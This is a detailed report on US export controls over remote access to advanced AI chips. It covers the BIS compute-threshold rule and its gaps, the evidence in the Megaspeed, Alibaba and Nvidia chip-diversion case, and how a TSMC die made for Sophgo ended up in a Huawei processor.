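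TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 2 × 495 × 16 (the exact figure is 15,832). A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, so 94 servers total 11,905,664 and 95 total 12,032,320. National Law Review worked out the same threshold for the newer equipment that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips.

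| Equipment | TPP of one unit | Most units at or below the threshold | Fewest units above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 (11.9 million) | 95 (12.0 million) |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 (10.4 million) | 5 (13.0 million) |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 (11.7 million) | 4 (15.6 million) |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new figure is less than half of that. Section 744.24 also counts all the computing power that restricted customers can use at a site, regardless of when the chips arrived, whereas the import allowance would have renewed each year.

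Law firms describe the count slightly differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to computing power supplied to "companies" from the restricted countries, and WilmerHale's description also uses the plural. Katten refers to "a" company and suggests tracking use by customer group. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent ten servers from Pellam. Their combined 100 servers exceed the threshold, but each firm alone is far below it. A cautious operator would add the ten together.

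The words "to or for" also cover customers from unrestricted countries. According to the passage that Holland & Knight quotes, the section applies if a data centre's customer is training AI models for a restricted company, helping it train them, or providing models to it. If a consultancy in a third country rents Pellam's servers and trains a model on Orrin's instructions, the computing power is "for" Orrin, even though Orrin has not rented anything. The phrase "providing models" could even apply to an independent developer that trains a model for its own purposes and then supplies it to a Chinese company. The phrase includes no method for deciding how much of the developer's computing power to count.

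### The majority-user test

In the rule's explanatory text, BIS also interpreted the 2023 headquarters test. It wrote that the words "for an entity" had never been limited to cases in which the restricted company receives the chips. In BIS's view, they also apply if the restricted company buys the chips directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre's computing capacity. BIS defined a primary user as one that uses more than 50 percent of total compute.

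Orrin rents 150 of Pellam's 200 servers, or 75 percent. Under BIS's interpretation, the supplier needed a licence for that sale before section 744.24 existed. Orrin's money might matter too, since a company that paid for nine-tenths of the equipment could be an indirect purchaser. The wording quoted by Holland & Knight does not specify how large a loan or prepayment would make a company an indirect purchaser.

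The majority-user test depends on a customer's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on an amount of computing power, so a rental can meet one condition without meeting the other.

| Pellam's H100 servers | Servers Orrin rents | Aggregate TPP for Orrin | Over the section 744.24 threshold? | Orrin the majority user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.6 million | No | Yes |
| 200 | 150 | 19.0 million | Yes | Yes |
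| 1,000 | 100 | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 90 | 11.4 million | No | No |

The distinction may also affect an operator's chance of getting a licence. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to most sales under the headquarters test.

Nvidia set a similar limit shortly before BIS published the rule. In November it told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That limit would keep Chinese customers in the minority, but a large operator could still exceed the new threshold. If Pellam had 1,000 servers and rented 490 to Orrin, Orrin would have about 62 million TPP, five times the amount in section 744.24.

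### Splitting the work among several operators

The threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which are sites connected physically or digitally so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot divide 150 servers between two linked buildings and count each half separately.

Rentals split among separate operators are harder to regulate. Suppose Orrin rents 90 servers from each of three companies. Together, the 270 servers provide about 34 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. All of that counts if the three sites work as a linked system. Otherwise, each site's total is 11.4 million and section 744.24 requires no licence for any of them.

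The rule partly addresses this. If each operator has only 100 servers, Orrin is the majority user at all three, and BIS's reading of the 2023 control applies. BIS can also notify particular companies that they need a licence for specified shipments because it sees an unacceptable risk. But neither measure works automatically against three large operators that are unaware of one another. It is also uncertain whether three sites become "linked" when only the customer's own software connects them.

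Such an arrangement would suit running a finished model better than training a large one. Chips training a single large model have to exchange data constantly, which is difficult between distant sites, but a finished model can answer different users' questions at sites in different countries.

Months before the rule appeared, several members of Tang and Tran's working group reasoned that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, a threshold would have to be about ten times lower to remain effective. A tenth of the present threshold is 1.2 million TPP, which ten H100 servers exceed. Section 744.24 would then apply to far smaller customers, and operators would have to investigate many more of them.

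### When a data centre changes customers

A supplier may sell chips to Pellam when all of Pellam's customers are local, and Orrin may become a customer a year later. The rule treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its own licence even though the chips have not moved. Whoever possesses the chips must obtain it, even if they had no part in the original import. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in writing, and must check the data centre's customers before shipping.

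BIS gave existing arrangements a 90-day grace period. A data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if it wants to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP is included. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. If an operator's main customer is Chinese, the original sale may already have broken the law on BIS's reading. BIS urges such companies to disclose the violation themselves, and Katten recommends that they talk to a lawyer first.

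An exemption lets restricted companies rent any amount of computing power that they use exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software a shop or social-media platform uses to choose what to show each user. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the exemption depends on how well the supplier knows what the customer is running. Katten also found that BIS appears to contradict the exemption in its explanatory text, where it wrote that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

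### The licence requirement for five countries

Section 744.24 covers chips that stay in place while a distant customer uses them. To address chips that might be moved on to China, BIS now also requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. If Pellam is in Malaysia, it needs a licence for every server, even if Orrin is not a customer, whereas in Germany it needs one only when its customers or ownership bring it under another control.

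BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and further licence requirements among the possible consequences.

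Exports to recipients with an American head office or ultimate parent do not need a licence if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports that list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for American operators, so the same company would need a licence to rent 95 H100 servers to Orrin.

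Separate rules apply to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describes a licence requirement with an exception for transactions among approved companies, and A&O Shearman says BIS reviews applications there with a presumption of approval.

These destination rules may push buyers elsewhere. Tang and Tran warned in February that if rented computing became harder to obtain, demand could move to providers in other jurisdictions or to smuggled hardware. Section 744.24 applies in every foreign country, so it would still cover a large operator that moved from Malaysia to Kenya, for example, but smaller rentals could still move.

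### Does BIS have authority over a service?

China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". American lawyers have raised two narrower objections, about how it treats the past and about the limits of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The objection about the past concerns the majority-user test, which BIS says has applied since 2023. BIS has a reasonable argument for part of this, since servers that Orrin buys and has delivered to Pellam are plainly "for" Orrin. BIS can also answer the objection that it contradicted its own 2009 advice, because that advice was about renting out a computer as a service and the 2023 control is about the sale of a chip.

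It is harder to argue that exporters should have known about the 50 percent line. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS published its reading three years later. Exporters also had reason to doubt whether the control was still in force during the year of confusion over the headquarters test. A server maker that sold to a rental company in 2024 or 2025, with BIS's old advice on file, could fairly complain that it had no warning, but this would not be a complete defence because BIS holds exporters strictly liable.

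The objection about the 2018 act also applies to the new section. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule, because BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* likewise describes the bill as expanding BIS's authority to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the new rule as an expansion to licence requirements based on services.

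BIS has its strongest case with new shipments. The EAR have long controlled where a chip goes and what the buyer will use it for, and a future rental is one such use. The case is weaker when Pellam already owns the chips and only takes on a new customer. The EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, which helps BIS. But the only new thing Pellam does is provide the service that BIS had described as outside the regulations.

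The limits of BIS's approach are clearest inside the United States. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 does not apply if Orrin rents a chip in a Virginia data centre, because the chip has never been exported. Tang and Tran write that the Remote Access Security Act could give BIS a clearer basis for licensing or restricting that access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and senators of both parties sponsored a companion version. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

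## What do the records show about Megaspeed, Alibaba and Nvidia?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys servers containing Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. Its customers include Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company, which could not have bought the same chips without an American licence. Until November 2026, many lawyers thought such rentals were lawful. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also moved chips into China, or that it is in practice a Chinese company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it when BIS added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

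No court has tested the evidence. Reporters and researchers gathered it from company registers, customs records, loan filings, internal documents and anonymous officials.

### Who owns Megaspeed

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road, and took the name Megaspeed in 2023. Many reports therefore date its founding to 2023 and name Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, as its founder. She was its director and managing director from March to November of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

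Tan Yong Pong joined the board on the day Alice Huang left it. He is also the only director of Swiftdata, the little-known Singapore company that now owns Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* describes a November 2026 visit to Swiftdata's registered address, where reporters found what seemed to be an interior design firm. The firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. When reporters visited Megaspeed's office a year earlier, they saw no sign of activity. Holding companies often have little more than a registered address, so the visit to Swiftdata does not prove anything improper, but an apparently unused office is odder for Megaspeed, the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

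It is harder to establish who owns Swiftdata. In December 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises the Bloomberg investigation. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, studied corporate records and found a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. This doesn't directly contradict Nvidia's statement, since an owner can have Chinese business partners without being a Chinese shareholder. C4ADS treated Megaspeed as a case of opaque ownership, separate from the smuggling routes it documented with shipment records.

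Alice Huang's role is unclear too. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, which draws on Reuters, calls her Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, although the registered owner is Swiftdata. Both descriptions could be right if she controls Swiftdata. She also kept working for the company after she left its board. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) reports that in June 2024 she stood beside Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a reception in Taipei for some of Nvidia's major Asian customers. A year later, American agents interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, 21 months after the change on the register. It did not answer when The Straits Times asked what she had been doing in between.

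Megaspeed's ownership matters even if no chip ever reached China. Bloomberg reported that investigators were examining whether the company was Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. If its head office or ultimate parent was in China, the headquarters test applied to every advanced chip it received from November 2023 on. In a letter to the Commerce Department based on the New York Times investigation, Senator Cotton's office (2025) wrote that Megaspeed's chief executive lived in Shanghai, that most of its executives worked from China, and that employees in its near-empty offices rarely saw them. If accurate, this is a reason to doubt that the real head office was in Singapore, but it would not settle the question because BIS has published no criteria for identifying a head office.

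### What Alibaba paid, and what it got in return

Nvidia brought Alibaba and Alice Huang together in 2022, before the October restrictions, The Information reported. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg story carried by Hindustan Times, relays that report. Alibaba was to rent Nvidia hardware from Alice Huang's cloud business, and the separate company that became Megaspeed was to own the hardware. Renting became much more important to Alibaba once the restrictions began. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, according to Bloomberg.

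Alibaba's side of the business ran through Apex Enterprise Solutions, which it set up in Singapore in July 2023. The Singapore register lists Apex's immediate parent as an Alibaba cloud holding company in the Cayman Islands and its ultimate parent as Alibaba Group Holding. In its accounts, Apex described its business as "providing procurement activities".

The strongest document on the financing is a pledge dated 18 June 2024. The Straits Times found in Malaysian corporate records that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had given Apex security over specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times described the pledge more broadly, as covering Speedmatrix's entire business.

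Apex took this security in return for prepaying rent, according to a person who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The person said Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed "and other companies", and that such deals were common between data-centre firms and their customers. The deal therefore resembles the one between Orrin and Pellam.

The share of the $4.2 billion that went to Megaspeed is not public. Bloomberg wrote only that Apex had provided "millions of dollars in capital". Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper would profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a motive to present the deal in the worst light, but the pledge it cited is real.

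The accounts are consistent with outside money having funded the chips. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in one year, far more than a company of its earlier size could have funded itself. Speedmatrix alone had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit ($2.14 billion) at the end of 2024.

A secured creditor of this size could have considerable influence over Speedmatrix, for instance by refusing to let it sell the servers. It is unknown whether Apex had or used such a right, because the public filings give neither the amount secured nor any terms about management. Apex would also have needed a licence to take the chips after a default, because Alibaba's head office is in Hangzhou.

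### What Megaspeed ordered and imported

Much of Megaspeed's hardware came from companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware, in its account of the New York Times findings, reported that one was Aivres Systems, an American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server company under American restrictions. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres even if it had been in force, because it exempts American companies regardless of who owns them. The servers went to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia.

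The Times investigation covered about $2 billion of purchases, which Senator Cotton's letter put at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales for the year. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with 136,000 chips between Megaspeed's 2023 launch and November 2025, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data company Big Trade Data. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion, for 2022 to 2025, but took the figure from press reports, so it is not an independent count. A $4.8 billion total is also in circulation, but it covers a different period.

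Customs records can show that hardware entered Malaysia or Indonesia and what the importer declared it to be, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it later left under another company's name.

Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's permit system would have extended to Southeast Asia. It appears to have been rushing to beat that deadline, but a buyer with lawful plans would have had the same reason to hurry.

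Reuters has seen 110 internal contract approvals worth $13.3 billion in total, with a deposit of $2.12 billion. These documents are the best sign of how large a business Megaspeed was planning, but they do not identify the end users or show hardware reaching China. The total is nearly three times the value of the imports that Bloomberg counted. The difference is not a measure of missing chips, because a company can shrink or cancel a contract after approving it.

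### How many chips Nvidia could find

Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres in 2025, according to inventory details that Nvidia gave American officials and Bloomberg obtained. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, then more than 68,000 Blackwells had been imported. Most had arrived over six months before Bloomberg published its count in December 2025.

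An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the warehouse stock matched the number outstanding. In mid-November, Nvidia said its visits confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and promised to visit again.

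American officials had already found Nvidia products still in their boxes at a site in Malaysia, the New York Times reported. Unused chips are not in themselves evidence of smuggling, because data centres take longer to build than servers take to deliver, and a company that bought early to beat a deadline could have to store its servers. A company that planned to send the servers elsewhere would also leave them in their boxes.

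American officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to run, according to Tom's Hardware. Its largest site by far had 68.4 megawatts of capacity, in a Malaysian complex run by Bridge Data Centres. A Blackwell chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about two kilowatts, so by a rough calculation the site could run around 34,000 chips, a quarter of the number imported. Older chips need less power and Megaspeed had other sites, so this doesn't prove that chips were missing, but running all the imported chips would have taken several more sites of that size.

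In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders in a letter that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer, for the whole 68.4 megawatts. Bloomberg reported this, citing people who knew of the letter, in a story that Free Malaysia Today also ran as *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Bridge gave the lenders no reason. What happened to Megaspeed's servers at the site is unknown, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had known of the change or visited recently.

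On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. A full count by serial number would be better evidence than anything now public, if outsiders could check it.

### The Shanghai data centre

The nearest thing to a link between Megaspeed and China is a building in Shanghai known as the Yangtze River Delta Project. Megaspeed showed investors an artist's image of it in a 2024 presentation, calling the site its largest data centre and giving the location only as a "specific area". Bloomberg matched the image to the project.

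Bloomberg later found restricted chips there. Its story of 27 November 2026, which also ran as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, described filings by two Chinese companies that had borrowed against their equipment. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. Shanghai Kezhan had described a Blackwell server at the site and also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips.

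Loan filings are good evidence that the equipment exists, since a borrower who invents collateral defrauds the lender. Bloomberg also looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found a matching model from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. It could not trace the rack further because Gigabyte would not disclose its customer.

Both borrowers are connected to Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed in November that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, holds 16.7 percent of Shanghai Kezhan through a company it bought from Alice Huang in 2019. NeXPower, a Tokyo firm, owns the rest. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls NeXPower. Bloomberg could not reach NeXPower for comment.

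In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia, where Megaspeed kept most of its servers. The customs form listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 each is about what a server with Nvidia's older Hopper chips costs. At that price the shipment would have contained about 42 servers. Bloomberg did not identify the sender.

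Bloomberg said it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. Its findings show that restricted chips reached a data centre that Megaspeed had presented to investors as its own. The amount of hardware identified is very small compared with the 136,000 imported chips, but the filings cover only what the companies pledged for loans, so the site may contain much more.

### Who owns, who decides, who uses, who learns

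Users and know-how have received less attention than ownership. Bloomberg found that Alibaba rented Megaspeed's capacity at many sites in Southeast Asia, but Alibaba's share of any one site is not public. Under BIS's majority-user test, that share could decide whether the original sales were lawful. Section 744.24 could apply at a much smaller share. Counted as H100s, 136,000 chips have about 2.15 billion TPP, 180 times its threshold. If they were all in one data centre, a tenant could exceed the threshold by using less than one percent of them.

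The public evidence about know-how consists of job advertisements. Shanghai Shuoyao sought engineers to work on H100 and H200 chips at an office complex close to the project. People who install and run such machines learn things that remote users don't need to know. No published record shows that staff from Megaspeed or Nvidia taught the Shanghai engineers. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information.

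| | Documented | Reported or alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns? | Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, and Alibaba owns Apex | Alice Huang controls Megaspeed; its owners may have ties to China | Who profits from Swiftdata |
| Who decides? | Tan Yong Pong signs as chairman and chief executive; Apex has security over Speedmatrix's assets | Executives ran the company from China | Whether Apex could veto Speedmatrix's decisions |
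| Who uses the chips? | Two Chinese companies listed restricted chips at the Shanghai site | Alibaba rented capacity at many sites; Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alibaba's share of each site; where the servers from Bridge went |
| Who learns? | A Shanghai service provider of Megaspeed advertised for engineers to work on restricted chips | Nothing specific | Whether Megaspeed passed on any know-how |

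### The investigations and Nvidia's "no sell" list

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. BIS inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia late that year. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month they carried out a check in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side. These dates come mostly from the two departments' joint statement of mid-November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises. The departments were answering critics at the time and had reason to stress how early they had acted.

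According to the same statement, Nvidia also put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, though some officials date the listing to August. Such a list does not bind other companies. Chris McGuire, the former American official who had criticised the gap in the headquarters test, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it. According to the conservative news site RedState, he also asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Speedmatrix and the Indonesian subsidiary (*Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

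Trade data give McGuire some support. Bloomberg counted another batch of Blackwell chips in November 2025, and The Straits Times found a record of an Nvidia circuit board for high-performance chips that reached Speedmatrix on 18 November. These could be late deliveries on earlier orders, or stock from a server maker or reseller. According to Senator Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, which would fit late deliveries.

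The list is awkward for Nvidia because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after the listing, that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes senators pressing him on this on 3 December 2026. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said he had known of government inquiries into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024" but learned of his own general counsel's ban only later and could not recall when.

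A company can stop selling to a customer under investigation without concluding that the customer is guilty, so the ban and the public denial are not strictly inconsistent. In carefully worded written testimony, Jensen Huang said that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. The standard in the EAR is lower than belief, since "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. At the hearing, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

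Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. They had detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, though by December she was no longer in custody. Bloomberg has since reported that she is in China. In November 2026 Singapore complained that the FBI and the Justice Department had given it only "limited" help despite repeated requests. Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of a violation and would welcome credible information. Singapore and Malaysia were looking into the matter with the best access to Megaspeed's offices and servers, while Washington had the American sales records.

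### Why the listing came in November 2026

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal charge, since a listing requires only reasonable cause and a majority vote. But it did not do so for about seventeen months after its agents visited the company. The trade truce with China probably accounts for some of the delay, because BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, but the truce cannot explain the months before that. The departments' joint statement gave no reason.

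Then the affair became a political scandal. American officials suspected that Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion Beijing called "groundless". Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang and resigned on 12 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed. He asked whether Nvidia had known its customer and whether it had sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Treasury had wanted the listing for months, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November and listed Megaspeed a week later, hours after Nvidia's board had brought Jensen Huang back at President Trump's urging.

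The order of events suggests that publicity contributed more to the listing than any new discovery did. Commerce has published no finding that contradicts this. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) quotes the notice, which gives as the reason a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion.

That wording matters most for Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because, it said, Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and it promised to pursue every legal avenue. BIS claimed only a risk, so Alibaba could be right about the past without contradicting it. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, said it was unclear what specific findings led to the decision. The listing may be the first for any unit of Alibaba. It changes little for advanced chips, because Apex already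 needed a licence for those under the headquarters test, but Apex now also needs one for ordinary goods under the EAR.

The other six companies include Megaspeed itself, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, another Malaysian subsidiary called MSFusion and the Thai subsidiary. Reports disagree about the sixth. The Straits Times lists it as a third Malaysian company, but Malaysia's trade ministry said that only two of the seven were Malaysian. The list leaves out the Indonesian subsidiary, although it and Speedmatrix were the top recipients of Megaspeed's shipments. Megaspeed owns 99 percent of the Indonesian company, which would have been enough to restrict it automatically under the Affiliates Rule, but that rule is suspended. The company still needs a licence for advanced chips, because the November rule requires one for every local buyer in Indonesia. The listing does not restrict its purchases of other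 goods.

Congress has continued to ask about the delay. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's handling of the case. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. After Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified in private, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, told reporters that the company probably had controls fit for a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), an NPR story. In his written testimony of 3 December, Jensen Huang listed changes Nvidia had already made, including new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls.

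### The missing Footnote 4

Some companies on the Entity List have a Footnote 4 designation. It applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a wider range of foreign-made goods to American law when they are meant for those companies. BIS gave none of the seven companies this designation, although McGuire said BIS had given it to earlier Chinese firms listed over their access to advanced AI chips.

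McGuire argued that, because of the omission, the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's processors. A listing restricts only items subject to the EAR, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Without the footnote, he argued, the listing might not cover a server that a Taiwanese company builds and ships to Malaysia.

Tom's Hardware answered that a different version of the rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS had kept that version's worldwide scope in the November rule. On that reading, a Blackwell rack from Taiwan is subject to the EAR whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. Being listed still makes a licence harder to get. An unlisted Malaysian buyer needs a licence under the new five-country rule but gets a case-by-case review, whereas Speedmatrix faces a presumption of denial.

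This answer seems the better one for the most powerful chips, but McGuire has a stronger point about everything below that level. Foreign-made chips of lower performance, networking chips and other data-centre hardware may fall outside the EAR if no footnote brings them in, and Megaspeed could then keep buying them without a licence. A company that already has tens of thousands of processors might need just this kind of equipment to use them. McGuire suggested that the omission of a footnote could be an oversight or a deliberate limit. BIS could correct an oversight by amending the entries.

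Neither version of the listing deals with the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia may have more influence over those chips. The day after the listing, its trade ministry announced it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to give the seven companies space, infrastructure or services.

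## How did restricted chip designers get chips made at foreign foundries?

Megaspeed's servers contained finished Nvidia chips, but a Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a factory abroad to make it. National Law Review lists this as one of three ways Chinese companies got advanced computing power they could not buy openly, along with renting it and having chips diverted. The factory's owner then has to judge what the chip is and who will use it, and both can be hard to establish.

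### Designers, foundries and packagers

Most companies that design advanced chips do not own a chip factory, so they send their design files to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit, called dies, on a disc of silicon. A packager then mounts one or more dies in a case with electrical connections. In AI processors, it usually adds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the processor with data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, is the world's largest foundry. TSMC and Samsung also package chips, but a customer can send its dies to a specialist packager instead.

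Unlike a company that sells finished chips, a foundry often cannot measure the performance of what it sells, because the part is unfinished. BIS (2025) explained in its January rule for foundries that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that working out a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the final product, and several modest dies can be combined into a processor above the legal limit.

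Foundries know even less about the final user. Their customer is the design company, which chooses the packager and decides who gets the finished chips.

In October 2023, BIS warned foundries that a product that would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into something more powerful.

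### The TSMC die in Huawei's processor

Huawei has needed a licence since 2020 to have chips made with American technology. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor, according to Money.bg's *САЩ са наредили на производител №1 в света на чипове да спре*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters story. TSMC reported the discovery to the Commerce Department. It also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because the die matched one it had made for Sophgo.

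Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei and said the American inquiry had no bearing on its activities, according to Evertiq's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China*. The match is strong evidence that the die in Huawei's processor came from Sophgo's order. How the dies got from one company to the other is not public, and no court has tested Sophgo's denial. American officials did not accept the denial, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 in a batch of 16 companies, two of them in Singapore.

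In November 2024, weeks after TSMC's report, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes to Chinese customers. (A smaller number of nanometres means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area.)

Estimates of the number of dies differ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that Huawei had bought more than two million through shell companies. It estimated that TSMC had made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI projects, only some of them in breach of American rules. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributed nearly three million to Sophgo's orders alone. The committee may have included dies that the institute counted under other customers.

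Even the lower figure, two million dies, would be enough for about a million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors, which use two each. The institute thought Huawei could build about the same number from its stocks. The committee cites an estimate by American officials that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If that was the limit without TSMC's dies, Sophgo's orders equaled about five years of production.

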